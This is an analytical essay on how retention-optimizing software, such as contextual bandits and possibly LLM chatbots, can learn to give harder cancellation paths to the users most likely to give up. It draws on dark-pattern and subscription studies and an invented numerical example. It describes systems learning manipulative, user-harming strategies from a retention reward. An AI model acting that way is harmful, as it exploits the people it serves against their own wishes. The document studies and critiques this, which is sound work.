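# Personalized sludge learned by retention-optimizing systems, and the question of intent in law

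## What sludge is and how software chooses the exit a user sees

Personalized sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want, such as leaving a service. The amount of friction depends on what software has inferred about each person. Suppose two people subscribe to the same streaming service at the same price and click "cancel" on the same evening. One answers a single question and her subscription ends. The other gets six screens: a reminder of the shows she will lose, a survey, an offer to pause, a discount, a better discount and a final confirmation. She stops at the fourth, meaning to finish at the weekend, and is still paying in spring. Employees wrote the screens and set up software to raise the share of subscribers who stay, but the software selected which screens each subscriber saw, and no employee decided that she should get all six.

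A case like this raises two questions. The first is whether software can, without anyone planning it, show the harder exit to the person most likely to give up. The second is how, if it can, this affects laws that a company breaks only if someone there meant to obstruct people or knew it was happening.

### The word and its definitions

The word "sludge" comes from Richard Thaler, an economist at the University of Chicago, who used it in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), an editorial in *Science*. Ten years earlier, he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had published *Nudge*, whose title became the name for any arrangement that steers people in one direction while leaving them free to go another, such as a navigation app that proposes a route. The editorial described sludge as "nudging for evil". *Sludge and Ordeals* (Sunstein, 2019) credits Thaler with the coinage. When the podcast Freakonomics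 Radio asked him about it in 2025, Thaler said he thinks the word is his but knows that others have claimed it. The word does not come from the original edition of *Nudge*, and Thaler and Sunstein did not give sludge a chapter until the 2021 edition.

Thaler and Sunstein have not always agreed on whether sludge requires bad intentions. In 2019, in Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler described it as "Friction and bad intentions." That year Sunstein used the word more neutrally, for any friction, large or small, that people meet when they want to do something, and he allowed that it could do good. In *Sludge Audits* (2020) he narrowed it to excessive or unjustified friction, which is bad by definition, but added that people may impose it intentionally or inadvertently. In *What is sludge?* (2022), Newall compared these definitions and argued for a wider one,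 covering any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgement. That would include gambling sites whose menus suggest deposit limits of up to £100,000 a month, even though these menus add no friction.

The term "friction" is broad enough to cover exits. The clause about intentions matters more. If sludge requires bad intentions, then six exit screens that nobody planned for any user are not sludge, and we would be settling by definition a question that needs evidence. It is better to use "sludge" for the friction itself, whoever or whatever put it there.

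The common division of sludge into intentional and unintentional has the same gap. Behavioral Scientist's *Intentional and Unintentional Sludge* gives an example of each from the first months of the pandemic. A closed New York gym keeps charging a member $50 a month and accepts cancellations only in person or by phone, with no staff there to answer. In England, a mother spends a week trying to get a school-meals voucher online, and then the shop's till does not recognize it. The gym knowingly created the obstacle and profits from it. The government wanted the mother to have the voucher, but poor design made it hard to get and use. On Freakonomics Radio, Thaler put subscriptions that start with a click and end with a phone call clearly in the intentional category; someone at a subscription company had told him that stopping the practice would cost too much money. Like the gym, the streaming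 service profits from the obstacle, but as with the voucher scheme, nobody meant this particular woman to get stuck.

### Friction that is not sludge

Some obstacles to cancelling a subscription are justified. Sunstein excludes prices from the concept of sludge, so a pointless form is sludge but a cancellation fee is not, even if the subscriber would rather pay the fee than fill in the form. He also distinguishes sludge from the "are you sure" question that stops someone from deleting a file by mistake, and from the security question that protects an account. A bank that asks for proof of identity before closing an account protects the customer from having a stranger close it.

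Such checks can reasonably differ from person to person. Behavioral Scientist describes a New Mexico trial that used machine learning to find the unemployment claimants most likely to attempt fraud and aimed its interventions at them. Friction can therefore be unequal without being sludge. It depends on whether the extra step serves a purpose that justifies the trouble, and Sunstein concedes that this is a normative question that can take some work to answer.

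An offer to stay is harder to classify. A discount that appears once, beside an equally visible button for leaving, gives the subscriber something to consider and delays her by a second. The discount becomes sludge when she has to get past it, and then a better one, to reach that button.

An exit path is the sequence of screens, questions, offers or calls between asking to leave and having left, and its length is something one can count. Awakan, Aroonwechkul and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning Trust*, propose a way to do so for financial apps. They count steps (S, moves from one screen to the next), inputs (I, fields the user must fill in) and prompts (P, interruptions such as warnings and retention offers), and they weight each by the effort it takes:

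C = w_s·S + w_i·I + w_p·P

In their illustration, signing up for a credit card takes three steps, four inputs and one prompt, while cancelling takes six steps, no inputs and three prompts. With weights of 1 for a step, 1.5 for an input and 2 for a prompt, signing up scores 11 and cancelling scores 12, which looks close to fair. But the weights are guesses, and raising the weight of a prompt to 4 changes the scores to 13 for signing up and 18 for cancelling.

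Awakan and colleagues prove that leaving takes no more effort than joining under every set of non-negative weights if and only if the exit has no more steps, no more inputs and no more prompts than the entrance. The difference in effort is the sum of the three differences in count, each multiplied by its weight, so if the exit has more steps, inputs or prompts, a person for whom only that count matters will find it harder to leave than to join. The paper treats the weights as unknown constants, but one can also read them as varying from person to person, since a prompt that one subscriber dismisses will stop another. The same six-step exit then takes a different amount of effort for each person.

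Their model treats the provider as an adversary who lengthens the path on purpose. "Each addition is defensible in isolation," they write, "and their accumulation is the attack." The count would be the same without an attacker. They acknowledge that it also misses anything done through wording and timing.

### The parts of a system that picks exits

Software that picks exit paths has four parts, and people supply three of them.

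The option set is the exit paths, messages and offers that the system may choose from. At the streaming service, it might include the single question, the six-screen version and a few paths in between. Somebody wrote each one, and the system cannot show a path that is not in the set.

The software chooses an exit using facts about the user, which specialists call the context. Chargebee, a company that sells subscription-management software, describes a feature called Smart Routing that gathers data from the web page, the billing records and the client's customer database when a customer clicks "cancel". It then sends the customer to whichever "cancel experience" is most likely to deflect the cancellation. In *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025), a review of the learning methods behind such tools, Tanković and Šajina list past purchases, loyalty scores, time of day and how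 recently someone visited as typical context. They add that the most valuable facts help to tell which option works best for whom. A fact that shows only that a subscriber is likely to stay, whatever she sees, doesn't help the software choose her exit.

The retention reward is the number that training is meant to raise, based on whether users stay or come back. A crude version is 1 if the subscriber is still paying thirty days after the click and 0 if not. A subscriber who stayed for the discount and one who gave up trying to cancel at the fourth screen both count as 1.

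Companies commonly train software to increase retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, calls retention an important business objective because it drives growth and revenue, and uses people's return to content they had saved as an early sign of retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that learning methods aimed at long-term value typically need carefully designed rewards and good feedback data. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a system that chose which contests to show users of the fantasy-sports company Dream11. Its reward gave revenue a weight of 1.0 and gave short-term engagement and long-term retention 0.5 each, and its first live test covered 6 million users. None of these systems chooses which exit a user sees.

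The software supplies the policy, which is the rule for choosing which option to show each user. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "behavioral policy" to distinguish this from company policy. A learned policy is usually a table of numbers that no employee wrote. Gilbert and colleagues warn that it can be the best possible policy for the specified reward and still fail to do what the service is for; people presumably do not use Twitter to maximize their time on it.

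### Who or what makes the choice

Some companies vary their exit paths without a learning system. In a fixed design, by contrast, someone chooses and approves one exit path for all users. Sunstein imagines a television network with this kind of sludge. People can subscribe with essentially one click, but they must cancel by telephone, after a long wait and a series of questions.

A segment rule tailors the exit to a group of users, but a person still chooses which exit they see. A manager writes that subscribers of more than two years on an annual plan see path C, and the software applies the rule. Anyone who opens the settings can read the rule, which usually has an identifiable author.

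In a typical A/B test, according to *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026), the company randomly assigns users to versions with fixed and equal probabilities until it reaches a preset sample size. Someone then reads the results and usually gives everyone the winning version. People can arrive at a bad exit this way without setting out to build one. Sunstein remarked that careful testing might show that it is optimal to make a subscription easy to start and "sludgy to stop". Gilbert and colleagues would call a company that tries versions and keeps what scores well a case of "human-driven" reinforcement learning.

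A contextual bandit automates the choice of exit path. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", the slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while playing.) When a subscriber clicks "cancel", the program uses data about her to estimate the chance that she will stay for each exit path, and usually shows the path with the highest estimate. It then records what happens and updates its estimates. It sometimes shows other paths because it would otherwise never collect data on them. One simple method picks a path at random in a small fraction of cases, say one in twenty.

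The correction is plain arithmetic. In the prototype that Tanković and Šajina built to choose retail offers, the program multiplies each fact x by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. Once it sees the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, it changes the weights:

w ← w + η(y − p)x

Here η is a small number that sets how fast the program learns. If the streaming service's program gave the six screens a 0.6 chance of keeping someone and she stayed, y − p is 0.4, and the facts that were true of her gain a little weight in favour of the six screens. If she left, y − p is −0.6, and those facts lose some weight. The formula has no term for patience, annoyance or giving up.

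Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward, including over sequences in which one action changes the situations that follow. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a contextual bandit as the single-step case, in which the choice affects the reward but not who turns up next or in what state. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, who worked on Microsoft's support assistant, say in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) that a bandit avoids the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of several earlier actions earned a later reward. On an exit path, however, later effects can matter. A subscriber who gets a discount each time she clicks "cancel" may learn to click it whenever she wants a discount, and a bandit that scores each click separately will miss this. A full reinforcement learner could also treat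 every screen as a separate action and pick the next one according to how she responded to the last.

The differences between these methods may be hard to see from inside a company. Chargebee offers random, rule-based and machine-learned assignment in one product. Hardt and Recht write in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that simple contextual bandits are so common online that most applications do not use the name.

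Companies also use A/B tests to decide whether to approve a bandit. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes a test of almost two weeks in which an online shop compared a bandit that reordered the rows of products on a page with a fixed order. On the web, the bandit raised clicks by 4.9 percent and the rate of orders by 2.8 percent. A manager can see from figures like these that the learned policy beats the fixed one on average, but not which visitor saw what. The streaming service could approve a bandit for its exits on the same kind of evidence, and the only record of the woman's six screens might be a log entry.

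## Why extra steps stop some people and not others

An effort cost is how much a given step weighs on a particular person, counting time, attention and annoyance. She completes an exit path if leaving is worth more to her than all the steps together cost her:

v > c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here v is the value of leaving, and each c is how much effort one of the n steps takes her. Suppose the streaming service charges the woman $15 a month and she gets $5 worth of enjoyment from it. She loses $10 each month she stays, so if she would otherwise stay for three more months, v is $30.

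Suppose a subscriber would waste $30 by staying, and each exit screen takes effort she values at $6. Another subscriber would waste only $12 by staying, but he values the effort of a screen at just $1. Both would get through a single screen. With six screens, she gives up because the effort is worth $36 to her, while he leaves because it is worth only $6 to him. The longer path has kept the person with more to gain from leaving. If v is the amount a person would waste by staying and c is the value of their effort per screen, and c is the same for every screen that person faces, then n screens stop everyone whose v divided by c is n or less. That ratio is 5 for her and 12 for him. A long exit would sort people purely by how much they want to leave only if c were the same for everybody.

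The effect of extra steps varies for ordinary reasons. A phone call in office hours is harder for someone who can't make private calls at work, and a page of dense text is harder for someone reading in a second language. Someone unsure whether "continue" means continue cancelling or continue subscribing has to stop and work it out. An easily deterred user wants to leave but tends to give up when the cancellation process gets longer, while a persistent user finishes even a long one.

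The value of canceling now also depends on what a person expects to do later. If the woman is sure she will cancel on Saturday, finishing on Wednesday saves her three days of wasted fees, or about a dollar, and avoiding one more screen may be worth more than that to her. On Saturday she can reason the same way and delay again. Someone can lose $10 a month until spring by putting off a ten-minute task.

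### How a company profits when customers stop

*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a company that profits from the effort customers must put into complaining, which the paper calls "hassle costs." The company limits what its first-level agents may pay out. A customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager, and she does so only if the extra money is worth the extra time and trouble.

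Suppose a customer deserves $40 back, but the first agent can offer only $10. Escalating to a manager would get her the other $30. She will escalate if avoiding the hassle is worth $20 to her, but if it is worth $35, she will take the $10 and the company will keep $30. Customers with small complaints also drop out, since they have little to gain from a manager. Dukes and Zhu's main result is that a company can make more profit with these tiers of agents than without them.

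*Why is customer service so bad?*, the researchers' account for general readers, argues that some companies may find it profitable to create hassle even when removing it would cost nothing. From 2015 they studied more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel and interviewed call-centre managers. Most of the centres had at least two levels of agents. One in India, which served a seller of language courses, forbade its first-level agents to give refunds and told callers who insisted to ring the American headquarters during business hours. The interviews confirm that companies use this structure but do not show how many callers it stops.

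The same account points to "a hidden layer of discrimination". Surveys suggest that dealing with customer service may be more of a hassle for women, African Americans and Latinos. If so, they will escalate less and get less back on average, even though the company treats every caller alike and doesn't need to know which group a caller belongs to. According to the University of Minnesota, where Zhu works, a company whose customers rarely escalate could also raise its prices or lower its quality.

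Dukes and Zhu also make a case for hassle. A shop that makes a customer bring in a laptop to prove it is defective stops people who are lying about the defect. The tiers screen out illegitimate claims as well as small ones, so part of what the company saves is refunds it didn't owe. This argument applies poorly to cancellations, because a subscriber who wants to stop paying only has to prove her identity and doesn't need a good reason to leave.

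Zhu adds that companies that depend on customers staying for years have reason to use fewer tiers, because frustration reduces customers' goodwill. This reason may be weaker when a customer is leaving, since the company is about to lose them anyway.

### People who never reach the exit

Many subscribers who would rather not pay never click "cancel". *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studies them using data from a large payment card network. When a card expires or is replaced, the holder has to actively renew her subscriptions, and they lapse if she does nothing. Across ten subscription services, cancellations were much higher in the months when cards changed. A chart in NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* follows people whose cards changed a year after they signed up. The share still subscribed drops when the card changes, then resumes its earlier,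 slower decline. We would expect this pattern if the card change ended the subscriptions of people who no longer wanted the service but hadn't cancelled.

Einav and colleagues estimate that these frictions roughly double sellers' revenues on average, for a given set of initial subscribers. They reach this figure with two models, one in which people don't pay attention and one in which switching costs deter them. In an earlier version, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023) estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenues by between 14 percent and more than 200 percent, depending on the service. They also found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treated as a sign of low financial sophistication.

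In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tested whether people foresee their own inertia, using 1.4 million readers of a European newspaper. In the summer of 2018, readers who hit the paywall got one of several trial offers at random. Some trials turned into paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended automatically. Prices after the trial were the same for everyone, rising to €34.99 a month.

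Automatic renewal discouraged readers from subscribing. When the trial on offer renewed automatically, 35 percent fewer readers took out any subscription during the promotional period, and 23 percent fewer did so over the whole study, which ran for 20 months after the trial. Many who did accept the offer ended up paying for a subscription they weren't using. Among 85 readers whose two-week trial had rolled over into a paid subscription, about half did not open the newspaper's site in the next two weeks.

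Miller and colleagues then fitted a model to these choices. It classes 46 percent of readers as inert, meaning that each month they have an 85 percent chance of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. At that rate, about 38 percent of them would still be paying after six months. Roughly nine in ten inert readers knew they were inert, which explains why so many refused the offer. The estimates are based on the few thousand readers who subscribed, and the inert share rises to as much as 64 percent when the researchers count subscribers differently.

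The model puts the cost of cancelling at only 22 euro cents, although readers had to telephone, write or use a contact page. These steps may have mattered more than that estimate suggests, because the model uses the same cancelling cost for everyone and its figure for inaction includes procrastination and reluctance as well as forgetting. A reader who dreaded the phone call and put it off for months could therefore count as inactive.

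The woman at the streaming service overcame her inertia for one evening when she clicked "cancel." If she stops at the fourth screen and then behaves like the newspaper's inert readers, she has about a 15 percent chance of finishing in any given month. Extra screens can therefore be profitable just by making her put off canceling, even if she still wants to.

### Experiments with extra screens

Researchers have also shown extra screens to randomly chosen people and recorded who gave in. They usually call such designs dark patterns, meaning interfaces that lead users to choices against their own wishes. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) told a representative sample of Americans that they were already enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, so declining it was a kind of exit. The plan was offered free for six months, then at $2.99 or $8.99 a month.

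The control group could decline the plan with one click. In a mild version, people had to choose "Other options", then reject a statement about protecting their data, then give a reason. An aggressive version added as many as three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second timer, and a trick question in which "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan.

| Version | People | Accepted the plan |
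|---|---|---|
| One-click refusal | 644 | 11.3% |
| Mild | 600 | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 518 | 41.9% |

These figures leave out people who quit partway, 9 in the mild version and 65 in the aggressive one. Counting them as refusals lowers the aggressive version's acceptance rate to 37 percent. The length of the path also doesn't explain all the acceptances. Of the 217 people who accepted in the aggressive version, 141 did so on the first screen, where the designers had preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)". The three timed pages accounted for 19 percent of acceptances, but only people who had already refused twice saw them.

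Tripling the monthly price made no detectable difference to how many people completed the steps to leave. By the formula at the start of this section, more people should have finished, because a higher price raises the value of leaving. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that six free months of a more expensive service may have seemed a better gift, which would offset the higher price later. People may also not have done the calculation at all.

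People who gave in to the aggressive version were no more annoyed than people in the control group who had accepted the plan. The anger came from those who held out to the end. If people react the same way when they try to leave a real service, a company that counts complaints will hear mostly from users who persisted and little from those its screens stopped.

Luguri and Strahilevitz also report that less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version, even after adjusting for income. In the aggressive version, the link with education disappeared after that adjustment. Conscientious people also resisted the mild version better, but not the aggressive one.

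The finding on education is weaker than it looks. The unadjusted coefficient linking education to acceptance was −0.19 in the mild version and −0.11 in the control group, where it was not statistically significant. The difference of 0.08 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.10. The data are therefore consistent with less educated people being somewhat more likely to accept the plan however the researchers presented it.

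In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a design's effect differs between groups. They asked 2,252 people in Britain to review the website of an invented investment product and then offered to sell it to them. With a plain offer, 48.8 percent clicked to accept. The share was 61.3 percent when the researchers removed the reject button from two successive screens, leaving only "accept" and "more information", and 70.5 percent when they made the reject button faint.

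Neither income nor education significantly changed the size of these effects, though modest differences remain possible. For the two screens without a reject button, the estimated effect shrank by 3.3 percentage points with each additional level of education, with a standard error of 2.5. The two experiments therefore agree more than their headline findings suggest, because both are compatible with education making a small difference, though neither establishes that it does.

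Age had a stronger influence, but its direction depended on the design. Each additional ten years of age raised the effect of the faint button by about five percentage points and lowered the effect of the two extra screens by about four, though the second estimate is only weakly significant. Zac and colleagues suggest that the extra screens work by exploiting impatience, and older people in their sample were more patient. A company that assumed older people were more susceptible to every design would therefore sometimes give a long exit process to people who were less likely to be stopped by it.

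Most people who clicked "accept" backed out once they reached a payment page. After the two extra screens, 9.6 percent chose an amount to invest, not significantly more than the 7.9 percent who did so after the plain offer. Subscribers rarely get this second chance to back out, because the service already has their card details and keeps charging them if they give up on cancelling.

Extra steps can harm poorer people more even when susceptibility is only weakly linked to income. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) warns that people in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to be harmed by subscription traps. Two people may be equally likely to give up at the fourth cancellation screen, but an unwanted $15 a month hurts the poorer one more.

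### Can software tell who will give up?

Software that personalizes an exit has to predict how much the extra steps will affect a particular person. Broad social categories seem to predict this poorly. Zac and colleagues cite a survey of American panel data by Stango and Zinman, who found more variation in biases within the most educated group than between the most and least educated.

Behaviour might tell a company more. Miller and colleagues used 54 measures of earlier browsing to try to predict which readers were naive, meaning inert without knowing it, and then simulated how the newspaper would allocate its offers. To maximize subscribers, it would give automatic renewal to 11 percent of readers. Naive readers would make up 10 percent of that group and 3 percent of everyone else. To maximize revenue, it would give automatic renewal to 79 percent, and naive readers would be slightly rarer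 among them than among the rest. A reader's predicted interest in the newspaper mattered far more than naivety.

This is evidence against easy targeting at sign-up, but it is less informative about cancellation. Readers who know they are inert protect themselves by refusing the offer. Once they have subscribed, this self-knowledge may not help them much, since in the model they fail to cancel as often as naive readers do. A service choosing a cancellation process can also use months of behaviour since sign-up, whereas the newspaper had only browsing data from before its offer. Miller and colleagues add that they could not check whether that browsing predicted naivety well, and classification errors would make targeting look weaker than it is.

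It is also unclear how much the burden of extra steps varies for the same person from one occasion to the next. Someone who gives up at the fourth screen with a child crying in the next room might finish all six the following morning. Neither Luguri and Strahilevitz nor Zac and colleagues tested the same people on different days, so their experiments cannot separate a lasting trait from temporary circumstances. The mixed results on age suggest that the kind of step matters too, and that a person who resists one design may give in to another.

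Software could still use a person's temporary state if there were signs of it at the moment of the click, such as the time of day or how quickly the person was moving between pages. Earlier attempts to cancel would be better evidence of a lasting tendency. If a subscriber has clicked "cancel" twice and stopped both times when offered a discount, there is a record of how she responds to this cancellation process, though someone who only ever wanted the discount would leave the same record.

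## How a system rewarded for retention learns to give some users a harder exit

With a record like that, a program needs very little arithmetic to choose which exit to show. Suppose the streaming service has two exit paths, a short one and a long one, and let x stand for the facts the software has about a subscriber who clicks "cancel". Let pS(x) be the chance that a subscriber with those facts stays after seeing the short exit, and pL(x) the chance after seeing the long one. Let R be how much more a retained subscriber is worth to the company than one who leaves by the short exit. Let c be what the company loses each time someone completes the long exit, through complaints and a lower chance that the person comes back.

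If someone who leaves by the short exit counts as zero, that exit earns R·pS(x) on average. The long exit earns R·pL(x), minus c for everyone who gets through it. The long exit therefore pays better when

R[pL(x) − pS(x)] > c[1 − pL(x)]

The left side is the revenue from people who stay only because of the extra steps, and the right side is the cost of annoying people who leave anyway.

A contextual bandit learns to make the same choice as this rule once it estimates each exit's average reward well, so nobody has to program the rule into it. The rule has no term for weakness or harm.

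Marketing research already has a rule of the same form. Haupt and Lessmann (2020), in *Targeting customers under response-dependent costs*, worked out when a company should send someone a coupon or retention discount that it pays for only if the customer accepts. They found that the company needs to estimate both how much the offer changes the customer's behaviour and how likely the customer is to accept. If the offer would have the same effect on two customers, it is more profitable to send it to the one less likely to accept, because the company expects to pay out less.

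On an exit path, the company incurs the cost c when a customer leaves. Suppose the long exit raises two subscribers' chances of staying by 18 percentage points each, one from 2 to 20 percent and the other from 60 to 78 percent. If R is $30 and c is $8, the extra expected revenue is $5.40 for each subscriber. The expected cost is $6.40 for the first and $1.76 for the second, so only the second gets the long exit. When the extra steps raise two people's chances of staying equally, the rule favours giving them to the person less likely to leave.

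### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of the people who click "cancel", 80 percent are persistent users, who have a 0.98 chance of continuing past each step. The other 20 percent are easily deterred users, who have a 0.80 chance. The short exit has one step and the long one has six. R is again $30 and c is $8.

A persistent user has a 0.98⁶, or 0.886, chance of completing the long exit, and an easily deterred user has a 0.80⁶, or 0.262, chance. The long exit therefore earns the company an average of 30 × 0.738 − 8 × 0.262 = $20.04 per easily deterred user. It loses an average of $3.66 per persistent user, since most of them leave anyway and each departure costs the company $8.

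| Users | Stay, short exit | Stay, long exit | Earnings per user, short exit | Earnings per user, long exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent (80%) | 2.0% | 11.4% | $0.60 | −$3.66 |
| Easily deterred (20%) | 20.0% | 73.8% | $6.00 | $20.04 |
| Everyone | 5.6% | 23.9% | $1.68 | $1.08 |

The bottom row gives the result an ordinary A/B test would produce. Giving everyone the long exit earns 0.8 × (−3.66) + 0.2 × 20.04, or $1.08 per user, against $1.68 for the short exit. A manager who counted these costs would reject the long exit, but one who looked only at the share of subscribers who stayed would adopt it, because that share more than quadruples.

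The software has no direct measure of who is persistent. Suppose it has a harmless-looking fact about each user, such as whether they watch mainly on a phone, and that this is true of 70 percent of easily deterred users and 20 percent of persistent ones. If 1,000 people click "cancel", 200 of them easily deterred and 800 persistent, then 300 are phone viewers, of whom 140 are easily deterred and 160 are persistent.

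For phone viewers, the long exit raises the chance of staying from 10.4 to 40.5 percent. This brings in about $9 more per person, against an expected cost of about $5. For everyone else, the chance rises from 3.5 to 16.8 percent, which brings in about $4 and costs almost $7. The bandit therefore learns to give phone viewers the long exit and everyone else the short one. Per 1,000 people, the company's earnings are:

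| Group | Exit | People | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily deterred phone viewers | Long | 140 | $2,806 |
| Persistent phone viewers | Long | 160 | −$586 |
| Other easily deterred users | Short | 60 | $360 |
| Other persistent users | Short | 640 | $384 |
| Total | | 1,000 | $2,964 |

That is about $2.96 per user, 76 percent more than the short exit earns when everyone gets it. The bandit earns more by giving only some users the harder exit, which had lost the A/B test.

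A retention offer, though not an obstacle, has also failed when sent to everyone and worked when sent to a selected group. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a company that sent an offer to all its customers, after which the share leaving rose to 10 percent. The company then used a model of who would respond to choose 30 percent of them, and the share leaving fell from 9 to 7.8 percent.

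### Who gets the long exit

Most of the 300 people who get the long exit in the example are persistent. About 142 of the 160 persistent phone viewers go through all six steps and leave, losing some time and patience only because they watch on a phone. The other 18 stay, whereas about 3 of the 160 would have stayed if they had seen the short exit.

Under the learned policy, about 103 of the 140 easily deterred phone viewers stay, compared with 28 under the short exit. In all, about 90 people stay who would otherwise have left, and about 75 of them are easily deterred. The 60 easily deterred users who don't watch on a phone get the short exit, and 48 of them leave.

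The policy is therefore a crude way to single out people who give up. If the software could identify every easily deterred user, the company would earn about $4.49 per user, so targeting by phone captures less than half of the possible gain. Because phone use is only a proxy, persistent users on phones also get the harder exit, which hurts both them and the company.

A much weaker proxy would also work. With these numbers, the long exit pays for any group in which more than about 23 percent of users are easily deterred, and 20 percent of all users are. The threshold is close to the overall rate because the long exit only narrowly loses the A/B test. If c were $12, the threshold would be about 38 percent, and the company would need a better proxy.

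### What the result depends on

The software can choose a harder exit only if its options include one. This condition is easy to meet because companies can buy such exits ready-made. The payments company Paddle documents a cancellation flow that suggests a cheaper plan, then offers a temporary discount, which the client can turn off, and then asks for feedback.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes its own messages, so it could answer a cancellation request with another question or another reason to wait, even if nobody had written that step. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) defines dark patterns in such models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent". It notes that they may be by-products of technical optimization and that their authorship is spread across data, objectives and prompts. If a company trained a chatbot to retain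 users, the chatbot could choose from everything it was able to write, and no one could read all of those possible messages in advance.

The program also needs data on how different people respond to the long exit. Suppose 1,000 people click "cancel" each day and the program shows the long exit to one in twenty at random. About 15 phone viewers a day will see it. After a week, the program will have about 105 results from phone viewers, and the long exit's advantage among them, $4.28 per person, will typically be more than twice its standard error. A medium-sized service could therefore find the pattern within days. An analyst could also train a policy without a new experiment by using the records of the failed A/B test, which would work just as well because that test also assigned exits at random.

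Such patterns can stay hidden when a company treats nearly all its customers the same way. In *Learning from Many Experiments* (2026), Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer analysed 140 text-message campaigns that a Middle Eastern telecom company had run as randomized trials over about two years. The company usually messaged around 80 percent of eligible customers. The researchers used a statistical model to pick recipients and tested its choices on data they had held back. Compared with the company's own choices, the model's raised revenue by 10.8 percent in the one-third of campaigns split most evenly between recipients and non-recipients, but lowered it by 2.6 percent in the one-third split least evenly. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a company that contacts nearly everyone learns little about how people behave when they aren't contacted.

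That study is also relevant to how a program could find a proxy. About 61 percent of the variation in how the messages affected customers was due to lasting differences between them that the recorded data did not capture. Recorded usage and contact history accounted for another 30 percent, and the design and timing of the campaigns for the rest. About 83 percent of the gain from better targeting came from these unrecorded differences, which the model inferred from how each customer had responded to earlier messages.

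If exits are like a phone company's promotional texts, a subscriber's past responses will predict her behavior better than the device she watches on. But a customer can ignore a promotional text, while an exit screen blocks her way. People also click "cancel" far less often than the company sends texts, so the record of any one subscriber's attempts to leave will usually be short, and the program may have to rely on less predictive facts that many people share.

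The reward must also count everyone who stays as retained, whatever their reason. In the example, the extra people who stay with the long exit all wanted to leave but gave up, and the usual reward counts them as the policy's main success. Suppose the company could instead identify the people who had changed their minds and count only them as retained. The long exit would then gain nothing and still cost $8 for each person who completed it, so the program would never choose it.

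None of these conditions requires anyone at the company to think about easily deterred users. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) made an early version of this argument about social networks, warning that software rewarded for engagement might find strategies that harm users "without the intention of the network operator". It attributed the danger largely to powerful neural networks whose strategies people cannot interpret. The example doesn't need such a network. Its policy is a single line that gives phone viewers the long exit. A manager could read it in a minute but still wouldn't learn from it why phone viewers stay.

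### Why the cost of annoying people matters

If c is zero, the right side of the rule is zero, and the system chooses the long exit whenever it keeps any additional users. In the example it always does, because nobody is more likely to finish six steps than one. Everyone therefore gets the long exit, so the sludge isn't personalized.

As c rises, the policy that earns most in the example changes:

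| Cost of each completed long exit | Who gets the long exit |
|---|---|
| Below about $4.76 | Everyone |
| About $4.76 to $15.19 | Phone viewers only |
| Above about $15.19 | Nobody |

Personalized sludge appears only in the middle range, where annoying people costs enough that the system gives the short exit to those who would leave anyway, but not enough that it gives the short exit to everyone. Personalization can even reduce the total amount of friction. If c were $6, a company that had to choose one exit for all its users would choose the long one, because the short exit does better only when c is above about $7.21. A bandit would give 700 of every 1,000 users the short exit.

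The crude thirty-day reward described earlier sets c at zero, so it should produce a long exit for everybody. A bandit with that reward might still treat people differently if pressure drove some of them away. Columbia Business School's *Some customers are best left alone* describes a retention campaign that led some customers to leave. Ascarza called the campaign "a wake-up call" that made people notice how much they were spending. Departures were highest among customers whose usage varied a lot or was falling, and among those who often exceeded their plan's limits. If a long exit prompted similar customers to finish cancelling, pL would be lower than pS for them, and the bandit would give them the short exit even with c at zero.

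Letting the system choose between kinds of obstacle could have the same effect. The faint reject button and extra screens that Zac and colleagues tested seemed to work best on different age groups. Given both designs, a bandit with c at zero could learn to show each age group the one that stopped more of its members.

### When annoyed users can leave

People who are not yet trying to leave push the system in the opposite direction, because they can leave if it annoys them. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) analyzes a mathematical model of a platform that repeatedly chooses how hard to push a user, for example by deciding how many newsletters to send. Pushing harder earns more, but each user has a hidden threshold and leaves for good if pushed past it.

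One might expect the platform to start gently and push a little harder each time. Johari and Schmit prove that it does best to push equally hard throughout, provided that each user's threshold stays the same. It should choose the level x that maximizes

r(x)[1 − F(x)]

where r(x) is the reward from one round and F(x) is the share of users whose thresholds are below x. If a higher level would be the best bet in the second round, after the user has put up with a lower one, it was already the best bet in the first.

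The risk that users will leave only partly restrains the platform. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward from each user who stays equals the level x, the best level is 0.5, and half of all users leave in the first round. The platform accepts this loss because the remaining users are worth more at that level than at a lower one.

This version of the model also has no personalization. The platform has no information about individual users and can tell that it has pushed someone too hard only when she leaves. Johari and Schmit leave facts about users to later research, but they do consider what happens if an annoyed user sometimes stays and the platform can see that she objected and adjust to her. In their numerical results, the best policy starts more aggressively when annoyed users are unlikely to leave, and more cautiously when they are likely to leave and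 future rewards matter a lot.

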